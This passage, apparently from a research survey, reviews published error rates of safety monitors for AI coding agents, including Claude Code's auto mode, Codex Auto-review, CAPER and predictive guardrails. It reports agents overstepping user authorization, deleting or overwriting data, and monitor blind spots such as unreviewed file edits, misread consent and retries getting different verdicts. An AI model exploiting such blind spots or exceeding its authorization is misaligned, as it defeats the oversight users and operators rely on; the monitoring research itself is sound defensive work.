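| Benchmark | Coverage without the loss | Coverage with the loss | F1 without the loss | F1 with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

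Without the calibration loss, the guard deferred about 60% or more of cases, although the operator in this scenario would have planned for at most 20%. With the loss, coverage stayed much closer to the target. The study reports this as a success, which it is for planning reviewers' workload.

The result doesn't show that the guard with the calibration loss makes fewer errors. That guard had lower F1 scores on the cases it decided, which would be expected if it also decided harder cases. A fair comparison would measure both versions at the same coverage. The threshold that failed to transfer caused too much deferral, which burdens reviewers but doesn't by itself let unsafe actions through.

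False alarms can increase sharply even when the calibration data suggest there will be almost none. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that flags an email agent's reply if its text overlaps too much with earlier emails. The detector is a simple logistic classifier, but a Transformer's threshold would be set the same way. Xiao generated legitimate replies with two language models and, for each model, chose a threshold that permitted at most three alerts in 192 calibration replies. Neither threshold produced any alerts on those replies.

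The test used another 192 legitimate replies per model, with new request templates and new formats for the source emails. The detector wrongly flagged 15 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 from the other (35.9%). If the calibration and test replies had been exchangeable, a threshold chosen by this rule would have flagged at most about 2% on average. In an earlier experiment where the two sets shared templates, the same approach produced no false alerts.

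Xiao changed the templates and the formats together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The general kinds of task, including quotation and the reuse of a template, stayed the same. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, with eight source emails for each. They therefore provided much less evidence than 192 independent replies would have, and a limit calculated as if they were independent would have been too optimistic.

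When an agent or its tasks change, the standard remedy is to recalibrate the monitor on fresh data. For its own experiments, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* claims a conformal guarantee after recalibration under the new conditions, but only an observed error rate when the old thresholds are kept. To limit the false negative rate to 5%, recalibration requires at least 19 new unsafe actions, and with so few the monitor would have to block all of them. If 0.1% of actions are unsafe, an operator would have to label about 19,000 actions to find 19 unsafe ones.

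## How often do deployed action monitors err?

The developers of two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, have published error rates for the monitors that approve their agents' actions. Interpreting these rates requires knowing which actions each monitor reviews and what information it receives.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, Claude Code sorts proposed actions into three groups:

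1. Some actions pass under allow rules. A fixed list covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, and users can add their own rules. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also pass without review, since developers can inspect them through version control.
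3. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. In March this was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier's first stage outputs a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which uses reasoning.

A company can edit the parts of the classifier's prompt that list trusted systems, actions to block and exceptions. The default prompt has more than 20 block rules, including one for force-pushes that overwrite history. The classifier checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorized the action, so a force-push that matches the rule passes only if an exception applies or the classifier finds that the user agreed to it.

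The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, when the input included explanations and results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because the classifier doesn't receive results in the chosen design, it can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name in a query result or made it up.

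By August 2026, Anthropic had begun giving the classifier some facts about the workspace. The classifier now receives the repository's status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and software checks whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans that month. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

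### Codex Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without requesting approval. When it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, such as reach the network or edit a file elsewhere, it requests approval, and under Auto-review a second Codex agent answers in place of the user. In April 2026 this reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort.

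According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives a shortened transcript. Unlike the input to Claude Code's classifier, this transcript includes relevant tool results and the main agent's visible updates. The reviewer can also run read-only checks for missing context, though it rarely does. A force-push to a server would normally need approval because it uses the network. Deleting a user's uncommitted files might not need approval if the sandbox lets the agent edit their folder.

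After a denial, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

### The first published error rates

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions. The first has 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second has 52 real overeager actions that an employee denied or someone flagged later. The third has 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company (exfiltration).

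| | False positive rate, real calls | False negative rate, real overeager actions | False negative rate, synthetic exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 17% means 9 misses in 52 actions, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. However, 6.6% of 52 is 3.4, not a whole number, so the rates may be averages over several runs. Repeated runs would not narrow the interval much, because they add no new actions.

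Anthropic's method of collecting the 52 actions could also make the classifier look better than it is. The set includes only overeager actions that someone noticed, and the actions people miss may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but adds misses. If both rows of the table describe the same actions, the first stage lets 6.6% of the overeager actions through and the second stage releases another 10.4%, so about 60% of the misses are actions that the first stage had flagged. For synthetic exfiltration, the share is about two thirds. The stages also differ in their instructions, since only the first has to err on the side of blocking, so these figures don't show that reasoning makes the classifier worse.

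OpenAI's figures from April 2026 are harder to interpret as error rates. Trębacz and colleagues took a sample of boundary-crossing actions that users inside OpenAI had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The 0.9% it denied resembles a false positive rate, but users sometimes approve actions they should reject, so some of these denials may have been right. When the researchers counted all actions, including those the sandbox allowed without review, the approval rate rose to 99.93%.

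In OpenAI's data, the same denials are about 1% of reviews but only 0.07% of actions. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 10,000 calls reached the classifier, so its 0.4% could be comparable to either figure.

For unsafe actions, Trębacz and colleagues relied on test cases that were at least partly synthetic:

- On overeager actions, Auto-review denied 90.3%, so it missed 9.7%.
- On actions that followed instructions planted by an outsider, it denied 99.3% in three categories. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers say that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that they often agreed with it.
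- On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, it succeeded on 96.1% of trajectories. Here a single denial anywhere in the trajectory counts as a success, so the reviewer may get several chances.

Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Testers have misled both companies' monitors into approving actions they should have blocked, and OpenAI says that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

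### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the command as a dangerous one, a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In one example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push. It also treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no change that was worth its side effects.

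This diagnosis may explain why so many misses come from the second stage, since a model that reasons about authorization has more chances to find something that looks like authorization.

Deciding whether an action is dangerous seems to be the easier part of a monitor's job. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this almost in isolation, using 22 commercial "decision models", which return a probability for each question in a single pass without generating text. The models judged synthetic tool calls against 23 rules about dangerous properties, such as permanent deletion of data. In the main experiment, the models did not receive the user's request.

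When each rule was a one-sentence definition, the eight leading models detected 85% to 90% of the hazards. When each rule also included examples and counterexamples, seven models detected 98.1% to 98.6%. The additions also reduced false alarms. One model, Jev 1.14, interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions, down from 77.

Beno works for a company that sells this kind of policy engine. GPT-6 wrote the test cases and their first labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again, so language models may find them easier than real cases. Still, the results fit Anthropic's account. Models can recognize dangerous operations well if the policy defines the boundaries, but they can't work out what a particular user meant from a list of dangerous operations.

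The study also shows how false alarms add up across rules as well as actions. With one-sentence definitions, the eight leading models had false positive rates of 1.2% to 2.7% per rule. But because each action had to pass all 23 rules, the models interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

Agents behave differently when users state what they authorize. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless tasks with permission checks turned off. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorized. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the runs without that statement and in none of the runs with it. The 17.1% is how often the agent overstepped, and it is close to the classifier's 17% miss rate only by coincidence.

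If the prompts in a test of a monitor state exactly what the user allows, the agent will attempt few overeager actions, and most of those will be easy for the monitor to judge, but people rarely give such complete instructions in ordinary work.

### Do people do better?

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the monitor replaces. Anthropic says that about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and for the people running those sessions, any blocked mistake is an improvement. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for a user who reads every request carefully.

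In the August figures, users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. To measure carelessness, someone has to insert actions that a reviewer should reject.

Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

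The testers would have added little as a second check, because they rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

This is strong evidence that people who click through many requests are poor monitors. It is weaker evidence about developers at work, who could lose their own code. The testers used an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have done them no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If many testers received the same few, the 89% depends on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases. The comparison also leaves out false positives, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

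Data from real use show a similar pattern. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harm counted as severe if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the gap can't be attributed to auto mode alone.

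### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Independent researchers found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests that left the exact target or scope unclear. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similarly named jobs belonging to other people. A fixed rule based on the ticket, owner and environment determines which jobs the user authorized the agent to cancel.

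The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something over 128 such tasks.

| Actions counted | Unsafe actions allowed | False negative rate | Safe actions blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

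The 95% interval for the overall false negative rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%.

File edits made up 36.8% of the actions. The test environments kept their lists of jobs, services and stored files in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the list instead. Auto mode allows such edits without review, but the agent made them because the tool was available, not to avoid the classifier.

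How often this happens outside the test depends on the project. In many projects, editing a file doesn't affect running systems until someone deploys the change, but in others, software reads the file and acts on it directly. One type of task, removing stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the false negative rate would be 37 of 58, or 64%.

Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so overall its blocks were no better than random. For job cancellations, it blocked 15 of the 30 unsafe actions it reviewed and 6 of the 17 safe ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For service restarts, it blocked 13 of about 40 safe actions, though the agent's retries after a block inflated that count. For branch deletions, where every action went through the classifier, it blocked only 5 of 22 unsafe ones.

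The classifier was stricter in environments labelled high-risk, but not much more accurate. Auto mode missed 74.7% of unsafe actions and blocked 34.8% of safe ones in these environments, compared with 88.1% and 9.2% in those labelled low-risk.

Ji and colleagues also suggest that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation instead of checking whether the user authorized each target. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. This evidence is weak. The two confidence intervals overlap (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), although the paper says they don't, and the trend is weaker and irregular within individual types of task.

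The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study is also limited because the researchers ran each task only once, with one agent model and simulated commands. Claude Opus judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall false negative rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

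### Why miss rates of 17%, 11% and 81% can all be correct

All three figures describe the same product, but they measure different things.

| False negative rate | Unsafe actions in the test | Includes actions that skip review? |
|---|---|---|
| 17%, Anthropic, March | 52 overeager actions that someone noticed | Apparently not |
| 11%, Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | No |
| 81%, Ji and colleagues, April | 142 actions outside the scope of an ambiguous request | Yes |

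The effect of unreviewed actions can be calculated. If a share $u$ of unsafe actions skips review and the classifier misses a share $m$ of the rest, the false negative rate of the whole system is

$$u + (1-u)\,m.$$

In the stress test, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were file edits, so $u$ was 35.9%, and the system would have had that false negative rate even with a perfect classifier. With the 17% miss rate from March, the system's false negative rate would have been about 47%. The file edits therefore account for a large part of the gap between 17% and 81%, and the classifier's higher miss rate on the stress-test tasks accounts for the rest.

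That higher miss rate is not surprising, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other. The correct verdict often depended on who owned a job or file, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that would list the owners. In the study with paid testers, by contrast, the commands were clearly dangerous and replaced the text of an unrelated request, so the conversation probably contained little that the classifier could mistake for consent.

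*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted tasks rather than actions when it compared six existing safety systems for agents, including auto mode with a different model as its classifier. With these systems in place, agents caused harm in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks on one benchmark and in 35.3% to 94.1% on another, where the harm was hidden inside the programs that a command ran.

No published rate therefore applies directly to any particular company. A company whose agents mostly run recognizable shell commands should expect fewer misses than one whose agents manage shared resources by editing configuration files. The 52 overeager actions are the closest to ordinary use, but they come from the developer's employees and are too few for a precise estimate.

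### Calls that a task doesn't need

An agent's record contains only the actions it attempted, so it can't show what else the monitor would have allowed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested which unneeded actions would be allowed by five systems that decide whether an agent's tool call may run, including auto mode. The study took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work, and generated calls that the tasks did not need. In a task about updating a rent payment, for instance, one unneeded call checks the account balance and another redirects a different payment to a stranger.

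The researchers weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. If $w_i$ is the weight of call $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the system allows the call and 0 if it blocks it, then the system's leakage is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A system that allows the balance check (weight 1) but blocks the redirected payment (weight 27) has a leakage of 1/28, or about 0.04. Without the weights, the leakage would be 0.5.

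Auto mode's leakage was 0.30 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34). Its unweighted leakage was 0.54, so it allowed more than half of the unneeded calls but blocked a larger share of the harmful ones. The other four systems had leakages between 0.08 and 0.13 in their standard configurations. A simple list that permitted every tool a task needed, with any arguments, had a leakage of 0.36. The researchers wrote this list from the correct solutions, so an operator could not have used it.

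Auto mode refused fewer legitimate calls than the other systems did, as a monitor with a high threshold would. It refused between 4 and 8 of 316 such calls, or at most 2.5%, while the others refused at least 5% of the same calls.

The leakage is not a false negative rate, because auto mode is supposed to block destructive, irreversible or external actions, not unnecessary ones. Under that policy, allowing a pointless balance check is not an error. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest come from the researchers' rules. The tasks are also very different from the coding work Anthropic designed the classifier for.

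Sharma and colleagues also ran the test three times with identical input. Auto mode's leakage stayed between 0.30 and 0.31, but any two runs agreed on only 95.4% to 95.9% of individual verdicts. In one repetition, auto mode allowed 80 unneeded calls that it had blocked the first time. An agent that proposes a blocked action again may therefore get a different verdict under the same conditions.

To get a verdict on a particular call, the researchers had to make the agent propose it, which they did with an instruction in the system prompt. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This fits a policy that treats the user's words as authorization, and it means the classifier gives little protection against a harmful instruction that the user wrote by mistake.

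### How far to trust the developers' figures

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the test actions and published the results for products they sell. Their posts don't include the actions, so outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the tests. Anthropic included the August figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an obvious interest in a favorable comparison.

However, a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to publish a 17% miss rate from real sessions and explain what goes wrong. Both companies also advise against relying on their monitors alone. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and OpenAI says that Auto-review should complement a well-designed sandbox, not replace it.

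Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and shared those that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, including the state of the repository and whether it was public. Apollo tested the new version on these attacks and on others that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

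The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the extra information helped with more than the attacks Anthropic already knew about. These results don't give a miss rate for ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

The independent studies have biases too. Ji and colleagues looked for cases near the limits of what a user had authorized, where errors are most likely, so their 81% is no more typical of ordinary use than the 11% for clearly dangerous commands.

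Many of these figures also describe older versions. The 17% and the 81% date from March and April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about the workspace. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer. The additional facts could reduce the classifier's misses, but they can't help with actions it never reviews. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues still described auto mode as allowing edits inside the project folder without review.

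## What can a monitor not know from the text of an action?

A user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what "clean" does. In one workspace, "clean" deletes only build files, which the compiler can recreate. In another, it deletes the source code and the repository's history. Wu and colleagues use this example to illustrate that a monitor reading only the request and the command gives both cases the same score, because the text is identical.

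The text of a command may not show what the command does, so a monitor may be unable to tell whether it is one of the destructive, irreversible or external actions that Anthropic wants its classifier to block. A better Transformer wouldn't help in these cases, because the information it needs isn't in its input.

### The lowest possible error

Let $x$ be everything the monitor reads, and let $p = P(\text{harm} \mid x)$ be the share of cases with that text in which the action does harm. A monitor that blocks the action is wrong in a share $1-p$ of these cases, and one that allows it is wrong in a share $p$. The lowest possible error on that text is therefore

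$$\min(p,\ 1-p).$$

Suppose "make clean" deletes source code in 50 of 1,000 workspaces. A monitor that sees only the command and scores every case 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the harmful cases from the others. With a blocking threshold of 0.1, it allows all 50 harmful commands, and with a threshold of 0.01, it blocks the 950 harmless ones as well. More training data would only help such a monitor estimate the 0.05 rate more accurately.

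The value of the missing information depends on how bad each type of error is. If allowing a harmful command is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one ($h = 99c$), the best policy based on text alone is to block all 1,000 commands, for a total loss of $950c$. A monitor that read and understood every Makefile would avoid this loss, so checking the Makefile is worth up to $0.95c$ per command.

How much a monitor can know about an action depends on what the monitor reads. If the agent wrote a Makefile during the task, the file's contents appear in the tool calls, and Anthropic has its classifier evaluate files that the agent writes and then runs. If the Makefile already existed, the classifier wouldn't receive its contents even if the agent had opened it, because the classifier gets no tool results.

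People who approve commands face the same limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, approval prompts that showed a command but not its effects contributed to the problem. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

Sometimes a command's effect is clear but its consequences depend on the workspace. Resetting a database, for example, is routine in development but can be catastrophic in production. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) tests coding agents on 716 tasks in isolated project workspaces. In 241 of these tasks, the request seems reasonable, but a README, code comment or configuration file shows that carrying it out would be unsafe. Across 13 models, agents caused harm in 82.5% of runs on these 241 tasks, excluding harmless failures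 and needless refusals. The agents could have opened the files, so access to the information was not enough to prevent harm.

### Running the command first

CAPER, the system that Wu and colleagues propose, gives the monitor evidence of what a command does:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
2. It runs the command in the container, records the program's requests to the operating system, and withholds the output from the agent.
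3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of protected data such as passwords.
4. A prompted judge reads the user's task, the history, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the judge allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the judge blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

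In one test, a user asked for a database migration with "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the judge blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. Auto mode allowed the original command in the same task.

### Dangerous commands and their harmless twins

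Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 682 SABER tasks that use only shell commands, and on their own benchmark, YoloFS-Ext. YoloFS-Ext has 102 dangerous tasks based on 13 small projects from Zhong and colleagues. In each task, the agent gets a harmless request to run a tool, which does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention.

Each dangerous task has a harmless twin that differs only in the tool's code. The request, command and all other files are the same, but the twin's tool does only the requested job. Blocking the twin's command is therefore a false positive. A monitor without access to the tool's code or effects should block dangerous commands and their twins equally often, apart from random variation.

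The researchers compared CAPER with six existing systems. Five of them judge text: CARE, which applies rules and sends unclear cases to a language model; the guard models TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard; and Claude Code's auto mode. The sixth, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them.

| System | Tasks with harm, SABER | Tasks with harm, YoloFS-Ext | Harmful commands blocked, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked, YoloFS-Ext |
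|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Auto mode, substitute classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

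The five text-based systems each blocked dangerous commands and their harmless twins at nearly the same rate, with a difference of at most one task. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands but only one of the 102 twins (95% interval 0.2% to 5.3%).

Agents caused more harm on YoloFS-Ext with TS-Guard than without a monitor. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all commands but only 8.8% of harmful ones. It may have blocked commands the agents would have used to inspect the tool before running it, though Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

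The researchers ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so its results don't measure the product that Anthropic sells. The comparison with CAPER inside Claude Code is fairer, since both used these two models. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER reduced the share of tasks with harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

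CAPER prevented harm on SABER, but its results are less favourable when completed tasks are counted too. The agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without a monitor and 48.6% with CAPER. The share of tasks in which it declined or paused before doing harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, although only 19.7% ended in harm without it. SABER has no harmless twins, so CAPER's false positive rate there is unknown and could be well above 1%.

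None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary work. In every dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext, the harm cannot be seen from the command alone. SABER's rates depend heavily on the agent and the scoring. Without a monitor, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks in Wu and colleagues' study but in 79.6% of the runs that Hu and colleagues counted. Wu and colleagues used only the shell tasks, included harmless failures in the total, and corrected scoring rules that had marked some safe commands as harmful. This correction could have favoured CAPER, which they developed, but CAPER also did best under the original rules, with harm in 9.0% of tasks compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

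### What a sandbox can't show or undo

When the judge allows a command, CAPER keeps the changes the judge has already assessed instead of running the command again, so a file change can't turn out differently after approval. The sandbox adds about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, on top of the judge's roughly three seconds.

Restoring the snapshot reverses only changes inside the container. It can't recall a message or restore a record on a remote service, so CAPER disables the network and reports only attempted connections. A force-push changes a branch on a server, so CAPER's report could show that the command tried to reach the server, but not which of a colleague's commits it would erase. An operator could test the push on a copy of the server, but the result would be reliable only if the copy matched the original.

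Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can't undo reading a secret. Their file system therefore requires approval before an agent opens a protected file, but lets the agent make most changes without approval and undo them later.

Who judges the effects also matters. With YoloFS, the agent itself had to notice and undo the damage. It undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 3 of those 66 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks where it didn't undo changes. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS and 60.8% with CAPER, where a separate judge decided before any change became permanent.

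### Predicting effects instead of observing them

A language model can predict a command's effects without running it, which would be especially useful for irreversible actions. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving a model the command and up to 16 of the files the command referred to. The table shows results on YoloFS-Ext.

| What the judge received | Tasks with harm | Harmless twins blocked |
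|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm about as much as observations did, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But predictions didn't reduce false positives.

Some of these false positives came from missing information. The predictor couldn't read compiled programs, and the judge blocked every harmless twin that used one. But the judge also blocked 46.2% of the twins whose tool was a readable script. The predictor had the script's code, so the cause must be how the models used it. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will delete a given file, but these scripts were short. Wu and colleagues think a prediction leaves the judge too uncertain to allow the command.

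Observed effects don't make up for a weak judge either. With a less capable model as the judge, the report cut false positives on the twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm occurred in 33.3% of dangerous tasks with the report and 25.5% without it.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four agent models with no predictor, with a predictor the agent could choose to consult, and with a predictor that could veto actions until the agent revised them. In the main tests, the same model served as both agent and predictor. One set of tasks covered digital workflows with rules about tools, records and information. The table shows scores out of 100 for following these rules and for completing the tasks.

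| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: veto | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The veto improved the safety score for all four agents, though it used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without a predictor. The optional predictor lowered the score for two of the agents. On simulated household tasks with the veto, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

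Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations for the uneven results. One is that the predictions are unreliable, especially for later steps. Models had to predict from recorded trajectories whether actions up to five steps ahead would be unsafe, and the recall of several models dropped sharply after the current action. Their accuracy stayed fairly stable despite the missed risks because most actions were safe.

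The other explanation is that agents don't use the content of the predictions properly. When irrelevant text replaced the predictor's explanations, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The predictor's judgment of whether the action was risky did not change, so the veto could still stop the same actions, which makes this evidence weaker than it seems. The result suggests that explanations helped the agent finish its task more than they helped it stay safe.

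When the researchers also reversed the risk judgment, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that completes almost no tasks will break few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

The researchers also replaced predictions with effects observed in a sandbox. The safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini but fell slightly for Qwen and GLM. The two studies test different kinds of harm, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with CAPER's. In the digital workflows, a violation often consists of using a tool or record that the agent's role doesn't permit, which a monitor may be able to recognize from the call itself. In YoloFS-Ext, the information the monitor lacks is the action's effect.

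### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder to test an import, and later publishes the folder as part of the project's documentation. Either command could be acceptable on its own. The copy command contains no sign that the agent will publish the folder. The publish command contains no sign of the customer list, so a monitor that reads only that command can't detect it. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory has the information it needs, but it still has to connect the two commands, which may be thousands of tokens apart.

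Hu and colleagues measured how often agents caused harm through several coordinated steps. The rate ranged from 5.7% of the runs they counted for Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The types of harm with the highest rates were unauthorized access (32.9%) and outbound network actions (30.8%). These agents had no monitor, so the figures don't show how many of these harms a monitor would miss. In some cases, blocking the last step might have prevented the harm. The counts also rely partly on a language model's reading of each run.

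A monitor could try to stop such harm at the first step by predicting what the agent will do next. But Zhao and colleagues found that predictions were least reliable for later actions, and blocking every step that might later contribute to harm would cause many false positives.

### Duties left undone

An agent can also cause harm by omitting a necessary step, so there is no harmful command to block. For example, an agent decrypts a backup to restore missing invoices, then leaves the readable copy on a machine where someone else's program can open it. Feng and colleagues call a missing step, such as deleting that copy, an unfulfilled obligation.

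One study measured how often a coding model omits required steps on SusVibes, a benchmark with separate tests for function and security. Among GLM-5.3's solutions that passed the functional tests, 56.9% left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.0% involved a forbidden action. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels after reading the trajectories of solutions that failed the security tests. The benchmark focuses on tasks where it is easy to write insecure code, so the shares are probably lower in ordinary work.

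Feng and colleagues asked 14 models to list the unfulfilled obligations in complete trajectories. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most, 49.0%, but its list was fully correct in only 9.2% of the trajectories with obligations. The three existing guard models found at most 5.6%.

A monitor that only has to decide whether the agent may finish has an easier task, because it doesn't need to list every obligation. Claude reported at least one obligation in 93.3% of trajectories that had any, and in 20.8% of those that had none. The scoring behind the first figure is somewhat lenient, since a trajectory counts as correct even if Claude named the wrong obligation.

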